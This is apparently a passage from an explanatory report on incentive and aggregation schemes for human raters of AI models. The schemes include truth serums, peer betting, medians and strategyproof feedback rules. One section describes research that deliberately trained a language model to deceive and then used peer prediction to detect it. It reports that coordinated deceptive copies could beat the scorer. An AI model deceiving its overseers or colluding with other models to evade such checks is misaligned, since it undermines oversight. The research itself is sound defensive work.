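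The result probably applies best to quick questions of taste. A patient who has already read a chatbot's answer can say without further work whether it sounded condescending, much as a player could report which sweet they saw. Peer payment gives the patient a reason to work out which answer pays best, when previously they had nothing to gain by lying. Matching raters at random may not be enough to stop them coordinating, because crowdworkers talk on forums. Gao and colleagues monitored several forums to keep players from discussing the game.

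### Telling people that honesty pays

The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, is too complicated to explain to most survey participants. Prelec suggested assuring them instead that they will earn the most by telling the truth. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". In a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, for example, participants read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top-scoring third would get an extra $0.50.

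People often say they would be more generous than they are, which gives researchers a way to test the serum. They ask one group to donate real money, a second group what it would donate, and a third group the same hypothetical question with the serum. Lehmann describes two experiments of this kind:

| Experiment | Real donations | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with the serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec (2013), share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
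| Barrage and Lee (2010), share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The Bayesian truth serum removed about 90% of the exaggeration in Weaver and Prelec's experiment but only 37% in Barrage and Lee's. In the second experiment, it worked no better than warning people that they tend to exaggerate, and it affected only women and people with little experience of such studies.

Weaver and Prelec also asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Participants paid using the serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items. When the researchers also paid people a small sum for every item they claimed to recognise, the serum almost cancelled the temptation to overclaim. Frank and colleagues asked people to flip coins and roll dice at home, and paid more for heads and high numbers. The serum reduced the number of suspiciously lucky reports, and showing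 people their running scores added little.

In the study closest to AI training, Shaw and colleagues (2011) had laypeople judge the quality of online content. Those told about the Bayesian truth serum judged more accurately than those paid by a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found no difference between the serum and a flat fee in a survey about health, well-being and language skills. But when the form had one answer already selected, people paid using the serum were slightly less likely to leave it unchanged, which suggests they took a little more care.

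As Lehmann points out, nearly all of these experiments tested the assurance and not the payment rule. Participants could not work out how their answers affected their pay, so the researchers could probably have handed out the bonuses at random and seen the same behaviour. The exception is an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec gave no assurance but showed participants their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. People may therefore be able to learn from their scores, which matters for raters who do hundreds of comparisons.

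Lehmann concluded in May 2025 that the assurance robustly makes answers more accurate, but a later test, *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), found evidence against this. A journal approved the study's design before the researchers collected any data. They asked 877 people on Prolific how far they agreed with socially undesirable statements. They expected people given the serum to agree more, but those people agreed less. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, did not help. The researchers didn't know the participants' true opinions, so they had to assume that more agreement meant more honesty. Still, if the assurance worked as well as the older studies suggest, it should have increased agreement. An earlier preregistered study, about philosophical questions, had found no effect.

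### Whether the assurance is itself honest

A firm that tells raters "you will earn the most by being truthful" may be telling them something false. The truth serum rewards honesty only if other people are honest, the pool is large enough and everyone starts with similar beliefs, none of which the firm can promise in advance.

Lehmann gives examples where the claim that the serum rewards truthful answers was doubtful or wrong. In one study, energy experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, received high scores, while those who predicted anything in between received negative ones. An expert who expected a 40% rise would have been penalized for saying so. In another study, researchers assured psychologists that the serum rewarded truthful answers about their own misconduct, but the same survey asked how many guilty colleagues would deny it.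 The researchers evidently expected some people to lie, and the serum's guarantee does not hold when they do.

Many studies also pay a fixed bonus only to people with the highest scores, as Frank and colleagues did. This changes the incentive even when the scores reward honesty. If an honest answer would reliably earn a middling score, a participant may do better with a risky answer that occasionally earns a very high one.

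One-off survey participants will rarely discover any of this. Raters who work for months and compare their earnings with colleagues might well, and may then distrust the firm's other instructions too. A firm that wants to use an assurance should first test it on questions with known answers, to see whether people who reported correctly would have earned more than those who didn't. It could then say truthfully that honest answers have earned more on average so far. If it pays by spot checks against trusted answers, it can make a stronger claim, because the report that earns a rater the most then doesn't depend on what other raters do.

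Lehmann reviews more than 25 payment rules of this kind and concludes that nobody can recommend them yet for science, policy or business. The main obstacle is their complexity, since a rule that people don't understand can't change their behaviour as its designers intended. Lehmann also argues that researchers should compare these rules with flat pay, which most people would otherwise use and which mostly works well.

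### Field experiments in India

Some of the best evidence for peer-based payments comes from people with a clear reason to lie. In *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) asked Indian farmers to report on their neighbours and told them that the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. Farmers lied in favour of family and friends when they weren't paid for accuracy, and paying them improved their reports. The improvement was about the same whether the researchers based the payments on later verification or on a peer-based rule, which is much easier to run. Roth and Rigol also estimated, under some modelling assumptions, that farmers would have expected to earn the most by being honest under Witkowski and Parkes's version of the truth serum.

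*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) describes a later, larger study in the city of Amravati. The researchers put 1,345 owners of very small businesses into groups of about five neighbours and had them rank each other on income, profits and assets. Some groups knew that the person they ranked highest would get extra tickets in a lottery for a $100 grant. In those groups, the rankings were 30% to 34% less closely related to the truth.

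Some participants were also paid using Witkowski and Parkes's rule. The researchers showed them a video with the basic idea, without explaining the formula, and told them that reporting their true beliefs would earn them about 100 rupees more on average, two-thirds of a typical day's wage. When the grant was at stake and people reported in private, payment more than doubled the accuracy of what they said about others. That estimate is imprecise, and across private and public reporting together the gain narrowly missed statistical significance. Payment did not improve the accuracy of what people said about themselves. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that did not change the conclusions.

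This experiment again combined a payment rule with an assurance, but Hussam and colleagues had better grounds than most for their assurance because they had calibrated the payments on data from the earlier work with farmers. They caution that participants responded to money for truthfulness but might behave differently once they had learned from experience how the rule worked. The result for self-reports suggests that peer payments would not stop raters from overstating their own expertise. A short test can check that expertise directly.

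### Rules that people can understand

A few researchers have used payment rules simple enough to explain. Karger and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting another group's answers. According to Lehmann, they recruited 1,284 people on Prolific for ten forecasting tasks and assigned them to flat pay, pay for accuracy, or pay for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record. Those who predicted the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay. They were not significantly less accurate than those paid for accuracy, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

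This result is encouraging, but the study tested something close to gold answers. Participants had reason to think that the superforecasters knew better than they did, so the best way to predict them was to look for the truth. Reciprocal scoring between two groups of equally uninformed people might work much worse. An AI company could use the version Karger and colleagues tested by paying lay raters to predict how a panel of pharmacists will answer questions about doses, even before the panel has met. As with expert-written gold answers, it shouldn't do this on questions of taste. A lay rater who knew something the pharmacists were likely to miss would also lose money by reporting it.

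Peer betting is even simpler. In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) have people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer is also a bet on how many others will say yes. Suppose that last month 30% of patients called a chatbot's answers condescending, and the stake is $10. Anyone who says yes this month receives $10 × (this month's share − 30%), and anyone who says no receives the same amount with the sign reversed. If 45% say yes, they each gain $1.50 and the others each lose $1.50. A patient who finds the answers condescending has some reason to think that others will too, and therefore to expect to gain by saying yes.

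The researchers tested whether peer betting makes people work harder. Participants had to pick the correct one of two boxes of coloured marbles. They could guess immediately, or complete a tedious task to see a marble from the correct box. Paying for correct answers raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting achieved nearly two-thirds of that increase without using the correct answer. The researchers explained the payments in full and did not hint that honesty was best, so the experiment tested the payment rule itself. It also fills the main gap in the candy experiment, because here an informed answer took effort.

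In a second study, people answered questions about whether they had broken pandemic health guidelines, for example by standing less than six feet from someone in a queue. More of them admitted it when paid through peer betting than when paid a flat fee. Participants also reported understanding the survey less well under peer betting, even though the rule was simple. Lehmann notes that in another study, a very similar rule had no effect compared with flat pay.

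Peer betting doesn't solve the problem of shared cues. If 95% of raters choose the longer answer and the expected share was 50%, then with a $10 stake, a rater who follows them gains $4.50 and an expert who correctly chooses the shorter answer loses $4.50. Baillon and colleagues assume that each person's signal depends only on what the question asks about, which excludes shared cues such as length.

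The peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rarer answers, also has some support. *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) developed a version for crowdwork. Lehmann reports that it slightly but significantly improved how well students graded each other's work in a real course, and that a later study with crowdworkers found a similar gain.

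The studies suggest that peer payments are most likely to help where raters would otherwise skimp on effort or have a reason to lie, and least likely to help where honesty is already the easiest option. A firm could test this on its own raters by paying some a flat rate and others under a peer-based rule, then giving both groups questions with verified answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75%, it would need about 1,250 judgments from each group, or more if each rater's mistakes are related. At $1.50 a judgment, the two groups would cost about $3,750 before any bonuses. Questions of taste have no verified answers, so the firm would have to assume that raters who respond well to peer payments on factual questions also do so on questions of taste.

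### Peer prediction between language models

Researchers have also applied peer prediction to the models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model by how much its answer helps a second, usually much weaker, model to predict what other models will say. Their method takes several models' answers to the same question and repeats these steps for each pair of answers:

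1. The weak model, here called the scorer, estimates the probability of the target answer when it has seen only the question.
2. The scorer reads the source answer and estimates the probability of the target answer again.
3. The model that wrote the source answer receives the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If the scorer raises the probability of the target answer from 1% to 4% after reading the source's answer, the source scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers the probability from 1% to 0.5%, the source scores −0.69. Every model takes a turn as source and as target. The method relies on the idea that someone who understands a tricky problem can often predict others' mistakes, while someone who doesn't understand it is little help in predicting a correct solution. The researchers prove that if all the models share the same starting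 beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them higher scores. If their beliefs differ, the guarantee holds approximately for large and varied groups.

To test this in training, Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then used a scorer with 135 million parameters and no answer key to score answers to questions in 85 subjects. Direct preference optimisation on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of the model's lost accuracy. This worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that they had not made deceptive, so the method seems to undo dishonesty without teaching the model anything new.

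The advantage over AI judges depends on model size. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether an answer was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

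Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so comparing the columns matters more than the size of the numbers. Small scorers did better than small judges, but at 3 billion parameters or more, peer prediction slightly favoured wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong scorer can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so it gains more from an honest answer and loses more from a deceptive one. AI judges did worse than guessing when tested with deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. A developer with a strong judge it trusts should therefore use the judge, but peer prediction is more promising for a model stronger than any trusted judge. The researchers advise choosing the scorer by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers.

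Most of the deceptive models in these tests were following an instruction to deceive. The researchers also tested the misleading model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human feedback, and weaker scorers again detected deception better.

The obstacle that Lehmann considers most serious for people doesn't apply to language models. Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, so the model doesn't have to understand the payment rule or believe an assurance about it. The developer can use a complicated formula without confusing or misleading anyone about what it rewards.

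Coordination between models remains a problem. Qiu and colleagues' theory covers one model that starts to deceive while the rest stay honest, but not several that do so together. In one experiment, they had four copies of a model answer questions and told some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. A much smaller scorer worked better, though its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Models could also coordinate without communicating. If a developer trains several of them on these scores, they could drift towards the same stock phrases because those make their answers easier to predict.

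Shared errors are also still a problem. Suppose three of four models have wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. An answer that repeats this mistake helps the scorer predict two of the other models' answers, while a correct warning may not help it predict any. The method's average scores tracked accuracy closely in biology (a correlation of 0.82) and mathematics (0.80), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge, less accurate answers tended to score higher (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models' starting beliefs differ more outside the sciences. Shared errors are another possible explanation, since models can check a calculation step by step but may all have picked up the same false fact from similar training data. Knowing whether two drugs interact is largely a matter of recall, so a developer would want pharmacists to verify a sample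 of the high-scoring answers before training on them.

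## Guarding against raters who want to influence the model

Payments for careful work are designed for raters who care only about money and effort, but some raters also care how the finished model behaves. A medical association may want chatbots to send more people to a doctor, a campaign group may want them to describe a dispute in the group's own terms, and an ordinary user may want shorter answers. Raters with such preferences can gain by misreporting their judgments, and a small bonus for honesty may not stop them.

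### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose five raters say how direct a model should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and the developer uses the average. The raters want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the average is 5 if they all answer honestly. The rater who wants 8 can raise it to 5.4 by reporting 10. The developer can't tell that this is a lie, since someone might really want a 10.

The other raters can do the same. If everyone pushes the average as far towards their own preference as the scale allows, the reports settle at 1, 1, 3, 10 and 10. The average is 5 again, but the raters now look sharply divided, although three of the five want something between 4 and 6.

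Using the median, or middle report, removes the reason to exaggerate. The median is 5 when everyone is honest, and it stays at 5 even if the raters who want 6 and 8 both report 10. A rater can move the median only by reporting a value on the other side of it. If the rater who wants 6 reports 1, the median falls to 4, which that rater likes less. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton favoured the median. He objected that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness," according to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of him.

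The median is strategyproof only if every rater prefers results closer to the number they want. It also does not depend on how far the minority's numbers are from the majority's. If three raters want 4 and two want 9, the median is 4 and the average is 6.

### What extra weight does

Giving experts more weight increases what they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the rater who wants 8 is an expert whose report counts three times. The weighted average is 5.86 if the expert is honest and 6.71 if the expert reports 10, a gain of 0.86 instead of the 0.4 possible with equal weights. Log-odds weights would give an expert who is right 90% of the time more than three times the weight of a lay rater who is right 65% of the time. The weighted median, with half the total weight on each side, still counts the expert's extra weight, but it is 6 whether the expert reports 8 or 10.

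If the developer learns the weights from raters' records, a rater can build a good record first and exploit it later. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes this weakness in methods that trust workers who rarely stray far from the majority. For example, a campaigner might do 100 routine comparisons, 95 of which the developer counts as right. If the developer adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record, the campaigner's weight is ln(96/6), or 2.77, about four and a half times that of a lay rater who is right 65% of the time. The campaigner then votes dishonestly on ten questions about the campaign's subject. Even if the developer later counts all ten as mistakes, the weight falls only to ln(96/16), or 1.79, still almost three times the lay rater's.

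Estimating each rater's reliability by topic helps, because raters then can't use a good record on grammar to gain influence over politics. On contested topics without an answer key, fixing raters' weights before anyone submits judgments is safer.

### How raters can manipulate comparisons

Raters who can only choose A or B have less room to exaggerate. If a majority vote settles each pair separately, nobody gains by voting for the answer they like less. But a reward model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently raters choose. A rater who slightly prefers direct answers might honestly pick them in 62% of pairs, but could make the preference look much stronger by picking them every time.

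Raters can also lie about one pair to change the result for another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons by the Borda count gives them a reason to. In the earlier example, 60% of comparisons came from lay raters who preferred B to A, but adding C, a copy of A with a spelling mistake, put A ahead of B by 70% to 60%. If slightly more than a third of the lay raters falsely say that C is better than A, A's count drops below 60% and B wins.

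Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled comparisons can nevertheless be strategyproof. They assume that honest raters always pick the answer they prefer, that the weights don't depend on the reports, and that the finished model is given the same mix of pairs as the raters were. Under these assumptions, the model in effect picks each answer about as often as the raters did. Lying about C would make the model choose the misspelt answer more often, which the liar doesn't want. But a chatbot trained to produce only the highest-scoring answers would never show C, so the liar would lose nothing. The proof therefore probably doesn't cover most chatbots.

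A developer could also have the model answer each question as a randomly chosen rater would want, which gives raters no reason to misrepresent their preferences. In the worst case, this method loses almost all the benefit of the best possible model, because a weak preference held by most people can override a very strong one held by a few. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it lost only a limited share of that benefit on four real datasets, including one of chatbot answers judged by 2,387 people.

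### The price of a rule that nobody can exploit

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who want the finished model to suit them. They assume that each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as thoroughness and warmth, and that each rater has their own weights. In one example, rater 1 cares only about thoroughness and rater 2 only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on thoroughness and 0 on warmth. The developer chooses the answer with the higher total.

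| Value of the answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| To rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| To rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| To rater 1, who pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the choice from A to B, and rater 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by claiming to care intensely about a feature that their preferred answer has but that matters to nobody.

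Without further assumptions, any method that prevents all such manipulation (a fully strategyproof method) can do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all five have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The shared second choice is best, with an average value of 0.99. But a classic theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof rule must essentially either let one rater decide, perhaps chosen at random, or limit the choice to two fixed options. A rater who decides alone picks their own favourite, which has an average value of only 0.2.

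The median avoids this theorem because it applies to a narrower problem, in which every rater has an ideal point on one scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend it to several features by assuming that the developer can adjust each one independently. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
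3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable estimates within those margins.

Raters can still gain a little from lying because the estimates are imperfect. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons per rater halve it. The gap in quality from the best possible model has a limit that grows roughly with:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

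Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons each rater makes. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater also makes 16 times as many comparisons. The method therefore seems better suited to a panel whose members each make many comparisons than to thousands of users who each make a few.

The assumption that features are independent is also demanding, since a developer can't always make answers both shorter and more thorough. In a mixed pool where lay raters outnumber experts, the median could reflect the lay raters' preferences even on safety. A developer could reduce this problem by taking a separate median for each group on matters of taste and asking only the experts about safety.

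### Payments between parties with their own reward models

Hospitals or company departments may share one model but want different things from it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a provider that asks each group for its size and reward model. The provider then trains a model to maximise the groups' total benefit, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The researchers prove that without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its preferences, for example by giving its least favourite answers even lower scores.

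One solution is to charge each group for the loss its participation causes the others. Suppose a medical association values a cautious model at $50,000 more than a direct one, while a patients' group values the direct model at $30,000 more and an insurer values it at $10,000 more. The cautious model wins by $50,000 to $40,000. Without the association, the others would have had the direct model, so the association pays the $40,000 they lose. If the patients' group instead claimed $60,000, the direct model would win. But the group would have to pay the association's $50,000 loss minus the insurer's $10,000 gain, which is $40,000 for a result worth only $30,000 to it.

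Under this payment rule, each group does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly, whatever the others report. If errors change a reward model's scores by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. In tests with Llama 2 7B, simulated groups wanted either harmless or humorous answers in one task, and either faithful or good summaries in another. A group that exaggerated its size or preferences got a model it liked better, but the payments cancelled the gain.

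The guarantee doesn't cover groups that lie together. If the patients' group and the insurer both claimed $60,000, the direct model would win even without one of them, so neither would pay anything. Calculating the payments exactly also takes an extra training run for each group, although Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation. The scheme makes most sense for customers who already share the cost of a model. It would be odd to charge raters whom a company pays for their opinions. The scheme also gives more influence to groups that can afford to pay for it.

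### Raters who want a larger weight

A rater may want influence or future work without caring which views the model learns. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, modelled forecasters who try to maximise the weight given to their forecasts. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, showed that standard ways of updating these weights can reward such forecasters for misreporting their beliefs.

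*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the idea to feedback for language models. In one of its examples, a platform gives a rater full weight for a forecast within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight within 0.5 and none otherwise. A rater who thinks there is a 60% chance that A is right expects a weight of 0.3 by saying so, but 0.6 by claiming 80%. Weights based on agreement can also reward misreporting. Suppose a developer starts by assuming that five raters are each right 70% of the time, and four of them choose A. Dawid and Skene's algorithm then gives the fifth a 99% chance of being right for choosing A and a 7% chance for choosing B.

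Hao and Duan's rule updates the weight after the platform learns the right answer:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error)

With α at 0.1, a rater who is 60% confident and reports 60% keeps 97.6% of their weight on average. They would keep 97.2% if they claimed 80%, and 96% if they claimed certainty. Honest raters keep the most weight because the expected squared error is lowest when raters report what they believe. Over many rounds, the platform's average error also approaches or falls below that of the best single rater. Taking the median also encourages honesty, but it doesn't identify the most accurate raters.

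In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small, older model, to judge whether a radio channel was busy, and their rule beat the alternatives. The reports came from radio receivers, so the test can't show how people would respond.

The rule suits questions whose answers someone can look up afterwards, such as drug doses, but not questions of taste. It also gives little protection against raters who want to change the model, since they may gladly accept a lower weight to do so. With α at 0.05, a rater who gives completely false answers for ten rounds still keeps 60% of their weight.

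### How likely raters are to do this

Anonymous paid raters have little reason to steer a model. Many don't know whose model they are training, and if 1,000 raters are weighted equally, one who exaggerates by two points moves the average by only 0.002. They have more reason to lie about themselves. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk falsely claim experience or other characteristics to get better-paid tasks. Even a small share of liars can outnumber the real members of a rare group. If 2% of workers are nurses and 5% of the rest falsely claim to be nurses, 71% of the apparent nurses are impostors.

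Still, ordinary people do sometimes give up money to shape an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people accept or reject proposed splits of small sums. According to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the sums were $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained it. They were promoting fairness and weren't exactly lying, but their choices would have given a developer a distorted picture of how people normally behave.

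Experts with professional interests are a more plausible risk because they are fewer, their ratings count for more and they may share an interest. Lawyers, for example, might favour answers that tell users to hire a lawyer. Kleine Buening and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of raters who slant a language model, but there is evidence from other fields. Hao and Duan say that weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain because they want influence, though forecasters may also fear complaints about unexpected rain. Hussam and colleagues found that Indian business owners ranked each other less accurately when the rankings affected who might win a grant.

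A lawyer may also sincerely believe that most people need a lawyer. Strategyproof rules don't correct this bias, because they only remove the reward for lying. The developer can include experts who don't gain when people hire lawyers, such as advisers at a free legal clinic, and check the lawyers' ratings on cases where independent experts agree that no lawyer is needed.

Users who click ratings probably pose the greatest risk of organised campaigns, because they choose what to rate and anyone can join. A median offers little protection against a recruited crowd. If three people who want a directness of 9 join the original five raters, the median rises from 5 to 7, while the average rises only to 6.5. *Users as Annotators* gives less weight to users who don't tend to prefer the better of two models. This would catch careless clicking but not a campaigner who rates honestly on every other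 subject. Inviting a random sample of users to rate randomly chosen answers would make it much harder for a campaign to fill the pool with its supporters.
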